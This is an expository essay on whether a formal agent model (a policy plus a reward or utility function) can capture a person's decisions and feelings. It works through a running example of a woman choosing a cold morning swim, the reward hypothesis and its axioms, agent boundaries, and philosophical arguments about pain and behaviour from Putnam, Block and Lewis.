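# Modelling a human brain as a policy: can a formal agent model capture how a person decides and how they feel?

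## What a formal agent model contains, and what a person would have to put into it

A formal agent model is a mathematical description of something that takes in information, acts, and then takes in more information, some of which results from its actions. It has two main parts. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of inputs and actions. A *reward function* or *utility function* assigns numbers to what happens, and those numbers define what counts as good for the agent. Economists use such models to study choice under uncertainty. Computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error with only a number as feedback. Psychologists and neuroscientists have adopted the same mathematics to study how animals and people choose.

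Fitting a person into such a model means encoding their *decision strategy* as the policy and their *net hedonic state* as the reward or utility. A decision strategy is what the person would do in every situation they could meet, including the ones they never meet. A hedonic state is how good or bad they feel at a moment, and the net hedonic state is their pleasure minus their suffering, treated as one number. A related term, *valence*, means the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience.

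One practical reason to try is prediction. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) reviews experiments that combine learning models of people's choices with brain imaging to find quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as how much each option is worth to the person. These models are normative, meaning that they describe the behaviour that would best achieve some goal. Niv gives two grounds for using them on real animals. First, evolution has shaped behaviour, so near-optimality is a reasonable first guess. Second, where that guess fails, the failure may reveal a limit on the brain or a different goal from the one the modeller assumed. Capturing a particular person's strategy, mistakes included, requires a descriptive model, which is usually messier.

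Other people want the encoding so that they can measure welfare. If reward were net hedonic state, the sum of the rewards in a life would measure how good that life felt. This would give utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, an exact measure of the well-being in a single life, which their theory now lacks.

### The loop between agent and environment

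Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the parts in a very general form. At each step the agent gets an input o (they call it an observation) and produces an action a. A *history* is the sequence so far: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on. The environment, e, gives the probability of each next input after any history. The policy, π, gives the probability of each next action after any history plus the newest input. Together they fix how likely every course of events is:

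P(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …) = e(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

The probability of a whole interaction is the product of the probabilities of each thing the world does and each thing the agent does in reply. The policy is a very long table that lists the probability of each action after each possible history, with no goals or feelings in it.

No real agent looks up its whole past in a table, so there has to be something inside it that carries the past forward. The *agent state* is everything inside the agent that affects what it does or becomes next. For a person that would include memories, hunger, tiredness and mood. It changes with each step:

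new agent state = f(old agent state, action, new input)

If the agent state holds everything from the past that still matters, the policy can depend on the state alone, written π(a | state). Much of the reinforcement-learning literature uses "state" for the agent's circumstances in the environment, which this report calls the "situation".

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has an agreed mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model is the Markov decision process, in which the present situation and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The paper mentions several recent proposals for an agent model, which agree on many aspects. But anyone modelling a person still has no standard list of what the agent model should contain.

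### Mara's morning

The example used throughout is Mara, who each morning either swims in a cold lake or stays in bed. Entering the water has a reward of −2, and warming up by the stove afterwards has a reward of +5. Staying in bed has a reward of +1, followed by 0. Swimming totals 3 and staying in bed totals 1, so her policy is to swim.

*Reward* is the number that the model assigns to each step, and the agent counts as maximising its expected sum. *Value* is the sum of future reward that the agent expects from a given situation. Niv writes it as

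V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where sₜ is the situation at step t, rₜ is the reward there, E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. Niv remarks that discounting fits the preference of humans and animals for getting rewards sooner. In Mara's case there is no discounting, so γ is 1 and value is a plain sum. When she wakes, the value of her situation is 3. Once she is in the water the −2 lies behind her, and the value is 5.

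*Prediction error*, also known as temporal-difference error, is the reward received plus the value of the new situation minus the value of the old one:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected. A learning system corrects its estimates by adding a fraction of δ to the old value, and the estimates stop changing when the errors reach zero. Here are some of Mara's mornings in these terms.

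| Morning | Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swim ever, no expectations | Enters the lake | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| | Warms up | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Usual swim | Enters the lake | −2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| | Warms up | +5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim, but the stove is out | Stays cold | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| A lie-in, against her policy | Stays in bed | +1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

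On a usual morning, the reward goes from −2 to +5 while the prediction error stays the same. On the lie-in, the reward is positive but the prediction error is negative. Reward, value and prediction error can therefore differ even over two steps, so anyone who wants to identify pleasure with a quantity in such a model has to choose one of them, or something else, and defend the choice.

A *utility function*, u, ranks whole outcomes or histories, and the agent chooses whatever maximises the expected value of u. For Mara, u(swim and warm up) = 3 and u(bed) = 1. The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order, because they determine which gambles she takes. Suppose the stove is out with probability p, and swimming then has a utility of −2. The expected utility of swimming is 3(1 − p) − 2p, which equals 1 when p is 0.4. She therefore swims if the chance of a dead stove is below 40% and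 stays in bed if it is higher. The scale is otherwise arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each would not change her choices.

Reward and utility can each be derived from the other. Bowling and colleagues note that, given a utility function over histories, one can define the reward for a step as the resulting change in utility, u(history with the step) − u(history without it). Mara's utility starts at 0, falls to −2 in the water and ends at 3, which recovers the rewards −2 and +5.

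### Where the reward comes from

Barto (2012) writes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the agent in a reinforcement-learning model is the component of an animal that handles reward-based learning, not the whole animal. Everything else belongs to the environment, including the rest of the body and much of the nervous system. The part that computes the reward, which Barto calls the critic, is inside the animal's head but outside the agent. On this account, the agent is only a part of Mara, and the −2 comes from the critic in her head rather than from the lake. Actions can also be internal, such as the release of a hormone.

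So a modeller has to draw an *agent boundary*, the line between the agent and its environment that determines what counts as input and what counts as action. If the line is where Barto puts it, Mara's reward of −2 reaches the agent from another part of her own brain. This complicates encoding a person, because whatever makes the cold feel bad may then lie outside the agent.

Barto also separates a reward from a reward signal. Psychologists and neuroscientists use "reward" to mean an object or event that brings an animal back for more, such as the hot stove. The reward signal is the number in the model, and it corresponds to the output of a reward system in the brain. The standard theory doesn't explain how that output arises. Any bounded function from situations to numbers can serve as a reward function, and Barto regards this abstractness as an advantage because it has let the mathematics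 develop without assumptions about particular animals or machines. His chapter does not cover computational theories of emotion. The theory also doesn't explain why warming up is worth +5 to Mara rather than +4, or whether the number has anything to do with comfort.

### The reward hypothesis is about goals

The broadest claim for reward is the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that whatever we mean by "goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents reward as something the user defines to get a desired behaviour, and adds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

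Bowling and colleagues make the meaning exact. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, or over gambles between histories, and work out when a reward function can reproduce that ordering. Their conditions are five axioms, the first four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
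- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if the agent prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse option there is a gamble exactly as good as any option in the middle. Mara's 40% is such a break-even point.
- Temporal γ-indifference, which Bowling and colleagues add: putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step, and may not change it in any other way.

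The first four alone guarantee a reward function, the change in utility described above, but it may depend on the entire past. A reward defined on single steps, the kind reinforcement learning normally uses, is enough if and only if all five hold.

Real people may well break these axioms. Abel and colleagues doubt completeness, since it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they note that independence rules out some attitudes to risk that people are known to have. The fifth axiom is hard to satisfy even in everyday choices. Mara values sitting by the stove highly after swimming in the lake but very little after a night in bed, so putting a swim before "stove" and "desk" widens the gap in value between them. The modeller can repair this by including her skin temperature in the input, so that warming up from the cold becomes a different step from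 sitting in a warm room, but this requires putting more of Mara's body into the model.

The axioms concern the agent's preferences between histories. They contain no terms for pleasure, pain or experience, and replacing the word "reward" with "score" throughout would not affect any proof. A chess program that gets +1 for a win has a goal in the full sense of the hypothesis, whether or not it enjoys anything.

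Reward often comes to look like feeling through a textbook comparison, in which high reward is somewhat like pleasure, low reward is somewhat like pain, and value is more like a far-sighted judgement of how pleased one is with one's situation. This comparison is harmless as a teaching aid. An essay on the ethics of reinforcement learning on the website Reducing Suffering starts from a similar claim, that pleasures and pains reward and punish behaviour and so teach an animal what to seek and avoid, and then raises the question of what to think of reward in computer programs. The claim is plausible, but encoding feeling as reward depends on the converse, that whatever reinforces behaviour is pleasure, which does not follow from it.

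Sutton discussed the matter with the philosopher Julia Haas at a conference in Toronto in 2023. According to Taha's report of the session, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, pleasure and pain often coincide with reward but are not the same as reward, and the two speakers disagreed about exactly how they are related. Taha's example is an athlete who endures pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. This is weak support for the distinction, because Mara also endures −2 for the sake of +5, and one can still suppose that each of her rewards is exactly a feeling. Accepting pain now for gain later shows that agents care about totals. To distinguish reward from feeling, one needs a case in which the total of the feelings differs from the total of the rewards.

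### Three questions about one person

"Mara has a policy", "Mara maximises a utility function" and "Mara's utility is how good she feels" are separate claims that raise different questions, though they are easy to confuse.

**Does a policy exist for her?** Having a policy requires very little rationality. If Mara tossed a coin every morning, her policy would give each option a probability of one half. If she swam only on days when she had dreamt of horses, that would be a policy too, with the dream as part of her agent state. But there must be a fact about what she would do, or with what probability, in every situation, and for a living brain that is less obvious than it sounds.

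**Does a utility function explain the policy?** A utility function can fit a policy without explaining it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct a reward for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The reward is +1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise, so following the policy maximises reward. For Mara, that means +1 for getting into the lake and −1 for staying in bed. These rewards fit her ordinary mornings as well as the original numbers do, but they don't explain her policy because they only restate it in another notation.

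The two sets of numbers predict different choices when the stove may be out. With the original numbers, she gives up the swim once the risk of that passes 40%. With the recipe's numbers, she swims whatever the risk, because the reward is attached to entering the water. A utility function starts to explain a person when it correctly predicts choices that nobody used to build it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly requires that preferences allow a comparison between any two ways of behaving, whereas the recipe only marks one as right and the rest as wrong.

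**Does that function measure feeling?** Suppose the original numbers pass every such test, and Mara turns back at just over 40%. The −2 is then a good measure of *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it, and choices alone do not reveal it. Perhaps the cold water feels like −4 to Mara, her other feelings match their rewards, and she habitually counts only half of the cold when she decides. She would still swim on the same mornings and turn back at the same risk, but her feelings on a usual swim would add up to 1, the same as if she had stayed in bed.

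## Whether a person's decision strategy can be written as a policy

Anything with inputs and outputs has a policy. A thermostat's policy is to heat the room if it is colder than the set temperature and otherwise not to. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. To learn something about Mara, we need to know what is in her policy and whether anyone could write it down.

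A person's decision strategy can be written as a policy if the modeller has fixed a starting moment and an agent boundary, and if physics gives the probability of everything her brain and body might do next, given their present state and whatever reaches them. The policy is a table with a row for each possible history. To fill in a row, the modeller starts with her state at the starting moment, works out her new state after the first input, and repeats this for each later input in the history. The final state gives the probabilities of her next action, which make up the row. If her brain is partly random, the modeller tracks a probability for each state it might be in.

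The argument fails for rows whose histories contain actions Mara would never take. If nothing could get her to swim in a thunderstorm, the table still has a row for what she does after swimming in one. No input leads to that row, and it is hard to see what fact about her could determine the entry. The modeller can fill it in arbitrarily, since it affects nothing she will ever do.

### How large the table would be

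*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews most of a century of measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it. The rates are in bits per second, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. An expert typist makes 10 keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Markus Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

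People seem to take in information at a similar rate. One record-holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. The other tasks in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

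At 10 bits per second, Mara takes in 36,000 bits in an hour. She could therefore have had 2^36,000 different hours, a number with 10,838 digits, and the table needs a row for each. By comparison, Alex's Notes, a set of online notes on Russell and Norvig's textbook, gives 10¹⁵⁰ rows for a table that plays chess and fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe. The count for Mara is on the low side because the 10-bit estimate discounts predictable and improbable material, so it covers only reasonably likely inputs. If she sometimes acts at random, her past actions don't follow from her past inputs, so each row must list those actions too.

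Her actual behaviour contains far less information than the table. If she is awake for 16 hours a day and lives to 80, she has about 1.7 billion waking seconds. At 10 bits per second, she produces about 17 billion bits of behaviour, or 2 gigabytes. In steps of one second, she visits 3,600 of the 2^36,000 rows in an hour. A decision strategy includes what she would do in the situation each row describes, but almost none of those situations ever occur, so watching her cannot fill in the table, however long it goes on.

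Writing down her policy therefore requires a compact rule that generates rows on demand. Pollett (2022), in notes for a university course, calls getting rational behaviour from "a smallish program rather than a vast table" the key challenge of AI. Some such rule exists, because her brain produces the behaviour. Zheng and Meister calculate that about 50 terabytes could list the strengths of all the brain's connections. They think far less would do, since the genome holds under 1 gigabyte and a century of non-stop perception at a champion's speed would add under 4 gigabytes. The lower figure depends on the assumption that unconscious stimuli contribute almost nothing to the wiring. A list of connection strengths also leaves out how neurons respond to one another. Still, even 50 terabytes is negligible compared with the table.

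Psychologists already write policies that describe how people choose in simple tasks. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) builds a policy from three functions: one updates the person's beliefs, one uses those beliefs to assign a value to each option, and one picks the option with the highest value. The paper evaluates the policy by the probability it gives to participants' actual choices. In one task, participants say which of two striped patches has the stronger contrast, and in the other they find out which of two actions is rewarded more often. A policy that fits these choices covers very little of anyone's decision strategy. A model trained on records of a person's whole life would cover more, but its predictions for situations the person never faced would still be guesses based on the situations they did face.

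### Where Mara ends and the world begins

Mara uses ten bits of information per second, but Zheng and Meister estimate that the cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. If the agent boundary is her skin, the input includes all the light that reaches her eyes, and the cones of one eye can transmit 36,000 bits in about 23 microseconds. If the boundary surrounds only the part of her brain that makes decisions, the input is what remains after filtering, but nobody knows where to draw that boundary. Zheng and Meister suppose that the filtering happens in several steps, and they know of no convincing proposal for what limits the rate to ten bits per second.

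The boundary also determines what the actions are. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled Rubik's cube solver who makes only a few high-level choices per second, such as which face to turn next. Practised finger movements, the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism convert each choice into a fast, precise motion. The action is "turn this face" if the boundary contains only the choosing, but a pattern of finger forces if the boundary is the skin. In the second case, the policy must include everything that produces those forces.

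Jiang argues that much of the complexity of behaviour lies in the loop between brain, body and environment. One pianist's pattern of brain activity would produce the same playing in another pianist only if the second pianist's hands, muscle control and ways of correcting errors matched the first's. A narrowly defined policy is therefore small partly because the body supplies much of the complexity, and it would not transfer to a different body.

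The boundary between agent and environment can also lie outside the body. Suppose Mara records lake temperatures in a notebook and consults it before she decides. If the notebook is inside the boundary, it is part of her agent state, like a memory. If it is outside, writing in it is an action and reading it gives her input. Her ordinary mornings are the same either way, but the policies differ. The policy table has rows for what she does after someone alters the figures only if the notebook is outside the boundary. Otherwise, altering them is tampering with the agent, which the table doesn't cover.

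The mathematics works equally well wherever the modeller draws the line between agent and environment, with a policy on the inside and an environment function on the outside. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, objects that this standard picture leaves agents out of the physical world, although brains obey the same physics as everything else. To address this, some formalisms remove the boundary.

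A modeller who keeps the line between agent and environment has to choose where to draw it to suit a purpose. A line at the skin is convenient for predicting whether Mara swims. Barto's line, which leaves even her reward system outside the agent, suits the study of how she learns. To capture how she feels as well, the agent must include whatever her feelings depend on, and nobody can yet specify what that is.

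### Blushes and random choices

Zheng and Meister do not count the force of a keystroke as information, because it does not change the text. They also ignore the typist's yawns and blinks, which are fairly predictable and add very little. They can separate signal from noise in this way because typing has a correct result, which a whole life lacks. They acknowledge that a rate would be hard to define even for dancing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks.

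Suppose a neighbour catches Mara running home in a towel, and she blushes. She doesn't choose to blush, but the neighbour may tease her about it, so the model has to include the blush somewhere to explain the teasing. The modeller can count the blush as an action, so that the policy covers everything Mara's body does, chosen or not. Or the modeller can treat her face as part of the environment and count the nerve signal that widens the blood vessels as the action.

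The treatment of hormones also depends on the boundary between agent and environment. If the boundary is at the skin, a release of adrenaline changes the agent's state. If the body is outside the agent, the release is an action, and its effects return as input when her heart starts to pound. The everyday idea of a decision strategy separates what she chooses from what merely happens in her, but neither version of the model does. Recording her brain would not separate them either, because people can prepare an action and then cancel it, as Jiang notes.

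The probabilities in a policy are hard to measure. *Intelligent Agents* points out that an experimenter would have to try each input sequence many times on an agent that randomises. The experimenter can do this with a robot vacuum cleaner by resetting it between trials, but Mara remembers yesterday, so a second trial has a different history and belongs to a different row. She visits each row at most once, and one action isn't enough to estimate a probability. In practice, modellers pool similar mornings and assume the differences don't affect her decision.

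The source of the randomness may also matter. Ostwald and colleagues distinguish a decision, which is internal and unobserved, from the action that follows, which may differ from it. Suppose Mara swims with probability 0.9 every morning. She might decide to stay in bed one time in ten, or she might always decide to swim but fall back asleep one time in ten. The policy has the same row in both cases, but in the second she never chooses to stay in bed.

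### Learning, drugs and injury

The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches away during the check, she goes back to the dragging step. According to *Intelligent Agents*, she repeats this plan even after dozens of interruptions. Her policy is fixed in the strong sense that the same situation produces the same action, however often the plan has failed.

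Mara learns. Suppose she has a new stove of unknown reliability and finds out every morning, whether or not she swims, if it lit. She starts as though she had already seen one success and one failure, so after n mornings with k failures she puts the chance of failure at

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

She swims if p is below her break-even point of 0.4. On the first morning p is 1/2 and she stays in bed. The stove lights, p falls to 1/3, and she swims on the second morning. That day the stove fails, p returns to 1/2, and she stays in bed on the third morning.

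We can describe Mara as following a learning rule that rewrites her policy each day, from "stay in bed" to "swim" and back, or equally as following one fixed policy of swimming if and only if (k + 1)/(n + 2) is below 0.4. In the second description, only the history changes. Any kind of learning, including learning how to learn, can be described as a fixed policy applied to a changing history, because Mara's current state results from her starting state and what has happened since.

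The price is that the mechanism disappears from view. Mara might keep two counts and divide. Or she might store her current estimate and correct it each morning by

new p = p + (x − p) / (n + 3)

where x is 1 if the stove failed and 0 if it lit, and n is the number of mornings before this one. This takes her from 1/2 to 1/3 and back to 1/2, just as counting does, and the two methods agree after every possible history. Ostwald and colleagues show a similar equivalence for their task with two actions. Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, leads to the same decisions as a Rescorla–Wagner rule, which corrects an estimate by a fraction of its error, if that fraction changes from trial to trial.

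The mechanism matters again when something acts on it directly. A drug or a head injury can change how Mara responds to information without telling her anything. The modeller can still treat the drug or injury as an input by adding rows for histories that contain it. But a drug that doubled the size of every correction would change the estimates of the Mara who corrects errors and not those of the Mara who counts, since she makes no corrections. Their rows for drugged mornings would differ even though all their ordinary rows agree.

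So nobody could work out the drugged rows from Mara's ordinary behaviour alone. They would need to understand the mechanism or observe her on the drug. After a severe enough injury, the rows may also no longer describe her decision strategy. The policy still assigns probabilities to whatever the survivor does, but the mathematics can't be used to determine whether the survivor is still Mara.

### When it helps to call the policy an agent's

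The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three cases. A falling stone is a poor candidate for the intentional stance, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. This network only reacts to the current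 position, so the intentional stance can suit a system that does not plan ahead.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal plus the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Both descriptions produce a policy, so the test compares two kinds of compact rule. If they start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

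P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

where each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible direct rules.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The direct rules used only the triangle's last move and the type of square in front of it, and the possible goals were the four balloons. In the table below, a lower score means the description made the path more probable. Each point of difference between two descriptions multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring one by about 2.7.

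| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

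The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, which is encouraging for modelling people. The fifth result depends on allowing the goal to change on the way, because with a single fixed goal the agent score is 92.1 and the device description scores better. A model of a person would also need to allow for changing goals, since people change their minds.

The formulas show which observations of Mara would help. Suppose an observer knows her rewards but not how often she slips up, and treats all slip rates as equally likely. If Mara acts as those rewards predict on ten mornings, the agent description assigns her behaviour a probability of 1/11. If all ten mornings were the same, a direct rule with an unknown slip rate also assigns it 1/11, so the observations favour neither description.

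Now suppose she hears a different risk of stove failure each morning and swims only when it is below 40%. The agent description still assigns her choices a probability of 1/11. A direct rule with a separate entry for each risk assigns each choice a probability of 1/2, or 1/1,024 for all ten, so the odds favour the agent description by about 93 to 1.

A direct rule of the form "swim if the risk is below some cut-off" would remove most of this lead and leave Mara in the same position as the thermostat. The observer would then have to change something else, such as how warm the bed is, and see whether her cut-off moves as the rewards predict.

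The test rules out goals tailored to fit the behaviour, such as the recipe that rewards Mara for whatever she does anyway. For ten different mornings there are 1,024 such recipes. An observer who spreads the probability evenly over them gets 1/1,024 for the agent description, the same as for the direct rule.

The verdict also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues consider an observer who allows every computable direct rule and favours shorter ones. Such a rule can contain a planner and a goal, so the length of the planner limits the advantage of the agent description. They suggest penalising slow rules as well as long ones. This fits Dennett's view that the two stances can describe the same system. Mara's brain is a physical mechanism, and the intentional stance is useful because nobody can predict what she will do in the morning by tracking each neuron.

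The test takes the agent boundary as given and uses only what crosses that boundary. A machine that looked up Mara's actions in a complete table would therefore get the same score as Mara.

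## Whether the same policy can go with different feelings

A machine that followed Mara's table would do everything she does, but it might never feel cold. If it never does, her policy does not determine her feelings. The argument for that conclusion has four steps.

1. Suppose a person's hedonic state is a function of their policy. Feelings change while the policy stays the same, so the function must also take in the history so far: feeling = h(policy, history).
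2. A function gives one output for each input, so two systems with the same policy and the same history would have to feel the same.
3. Two systems with the same policy and the same history could feel different.
4. So there is no such function, and anyone who wants to know how an agent feels has to look at the agent state.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Step 4 also contains the assumption that nothing outside the agent affects how it feels except through its history.

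An example of step 3 needs two systems that match on every row of the table. The Mara who feels the cold as −4 and counts only half of it when she decides is not yet an example. She swims on the same mornings as a Mara who feels it as −2, but a policy also covers what people say, and the table has rows for a friend asking how bad the water was. The two Maras would probably give different answers.

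### People who never show pain

In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) argues against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that statements about minds are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. He compares pain to polio. People first explained the word "polio" by its symptoms, but once doctors had found the virus, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. Putnam thinks pain is likewise distinct from wincing and groaning, because it is their usual cause.

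Putnam's super-Spartans are people who have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, never to wince or cry out. They feel pain and dislike it, and will say so in a pleasant, even voice. Saying so is behaviour, so their policy still differs from that of people who feel nothing. Putnam therefore imagines super-super-Spartans, who pretend not to know what pain is. He concludes that no claim about behaviour follows from the bare statement that someone is in pain, not even a claim qualified with "normally" or "probably".

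Sharing a policy takes more than behaving alike, however, because a policy also covers situations that never arise. Putnam describes a super-Spartan who converts to our way of thinking, starts to wince, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. If an argument or a drug could convert a super-super-Spartan in the same way, his policy includes situations in which he describes his earlier pain. Someone who had never felt pain would have none to describe. The two policies match only if nothing could make the super-super-Spartan talk about his pain, or if the painless person would invent the same story in the same circumstances. Both seem possible, but they are much stranger than stoicism.

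Putnam argues that scientists could detect such hidden pain, answering a possible behaviourist objection that nobody ever could and that the story therefore has no real content. He imagines that human brains emit "V-waves", which scientists learn to decode into a person's unspoken thoughts, and that the super-super-Spartans' V-waves decode into coherent complaints about pain. He thinks inferring pain from these waves would be as sound as inferring from lines in the Sun's light that it contains cadmium, which scientists do without heating any cadmium there. He allows that later evidence could overturn the inference to pain.

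The V-waves would show whether these people feel pain, but they also leave the body. A modeller who counts everything that crosses the skin as output has to include them in the policy, so the person in pain and the painless person have different policies. The example therefore supports step 3 only if "action" means overt behaviour.

Behaviourists can also defend their view by appealing to capacities. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system would do given each input, from a capacity, which is what it would do given each input and certain internal states. A super-super-Spartan has the capacity to scream, since he would scream if he stopped caring about his family's honour. But a rule whose conditions include internal states describes the agent state, so this defence abandons the claim that the policy is enough.

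### A mind in a table

Block's example is a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every hour-long string of sentences in which one party's replies all make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that start with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for strings that start with all three sentences so far, and so on. With 100 sentences per conversation and 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

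Block concludes that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He accepts that Martians with mental machinery very different from ours could be intelligent, but holds that a system that only retrieves stored replies is not. He adds that the same method could in principle run a robot that acts as a person would in every situation.

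Block's conclusion is about intelligence, so applying it to feeling takes a further step. When Mara's table-driven double enters the lake, it adds the latest input to its record of past inputs and finds the matching row. Anyone who thinks the double feels cold has to hold that this is enough for a feeling. Block points out that such a machine could also come about by cosmic accident, without programmers working out what Mara would do. In that case, the feelings could not have occurred earlier, during the programmers' work.

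Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This definition excludes the table, but Block replies that it does so by setting a condition on what happens inside the system, so it supports his point that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. A behaviourist about feeling who says that only a compact system with Mara's policy must feel as she does likewise concedes that feeling depends on more than behaviour.

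One weakness of the table is that nobody could build it. Block needs only a logically possible machine because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, but someone who models real people may care only about systems that could exist. Another of his examples is more useful to them. In it, a robot double of a person contains a computer that uses a complete theory of the person's psychology, rather than a giant table, to work out what the person would do next. Block finds it far from obvious that manipulating descriptions of someone's emotions amounts to having emotions. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, can answer that the robot does feel if its internal states affect one another as the person's do. Block doubts that they would. This disagreement is about what happens inside the robot, so knowing the robot's policy doesn't help to settle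 it.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

David Lewis's 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* describes two imaginary people. When the madman is in pain, he thinks about mathematics, snaps his fingers and does not want the pain to stop. The Martian responds to injury as we do, but he has cavities in his feet that fill with fluid where we have active nerve fibres. Lewis holds that both could be in pain. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) sets out the difficulty this creates. Functionalism does not count the madman's state as pain, because it lacks pain's usual causes and effects, and the identity theory does not count the Martian's, because it equates pain with a particular physical state.

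The Martian does not support step 3, since he behaves as we do and feels what we feel. The madman has an unusual policy, so he supports step 3 only when paired with someone who does mathematics and snaps his fingers in the same circumstances but feels fine. If both men are asked whether anything hurts and the madman says yes, their policies differ. If he says no because he does not believe he is in pain, it is hard to say what is left of the pain. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, accepts that part of the causal role of pain is to produce the judgement that one is in pain. A functionalist can therefore reply that a man whose state has none of the effects of pain is not in pain.

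Lewis's solution is that pain, for any creature, is the state that plays the pain role in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that makes other humans wince. Lewis insists that this is a theory of how pain feels, since having pain and feeling pain are the same thing. If he is right, the assumption in step 4 is false. Two madmen with identical agent states could differ in whether they are in pain because they belong to different populations, and examining either man alone would not reveal the difference. Many people will find this hard to accept, because how the madman feels seems to have nothing to do with other people's brains.

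### Asymbolia and covert awareness

Feeling and behaviour can separate after some brain injuries, not only in thought experiments. People with *pain asymbolia* recognise a pinprick as painful but do not pull away, and some smile or laugh. *Asymbolia for Pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six such patients. In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek argues that these patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein disagrees in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows*. He thinks the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, so we can learn little from their indifference about what pain itself is like.

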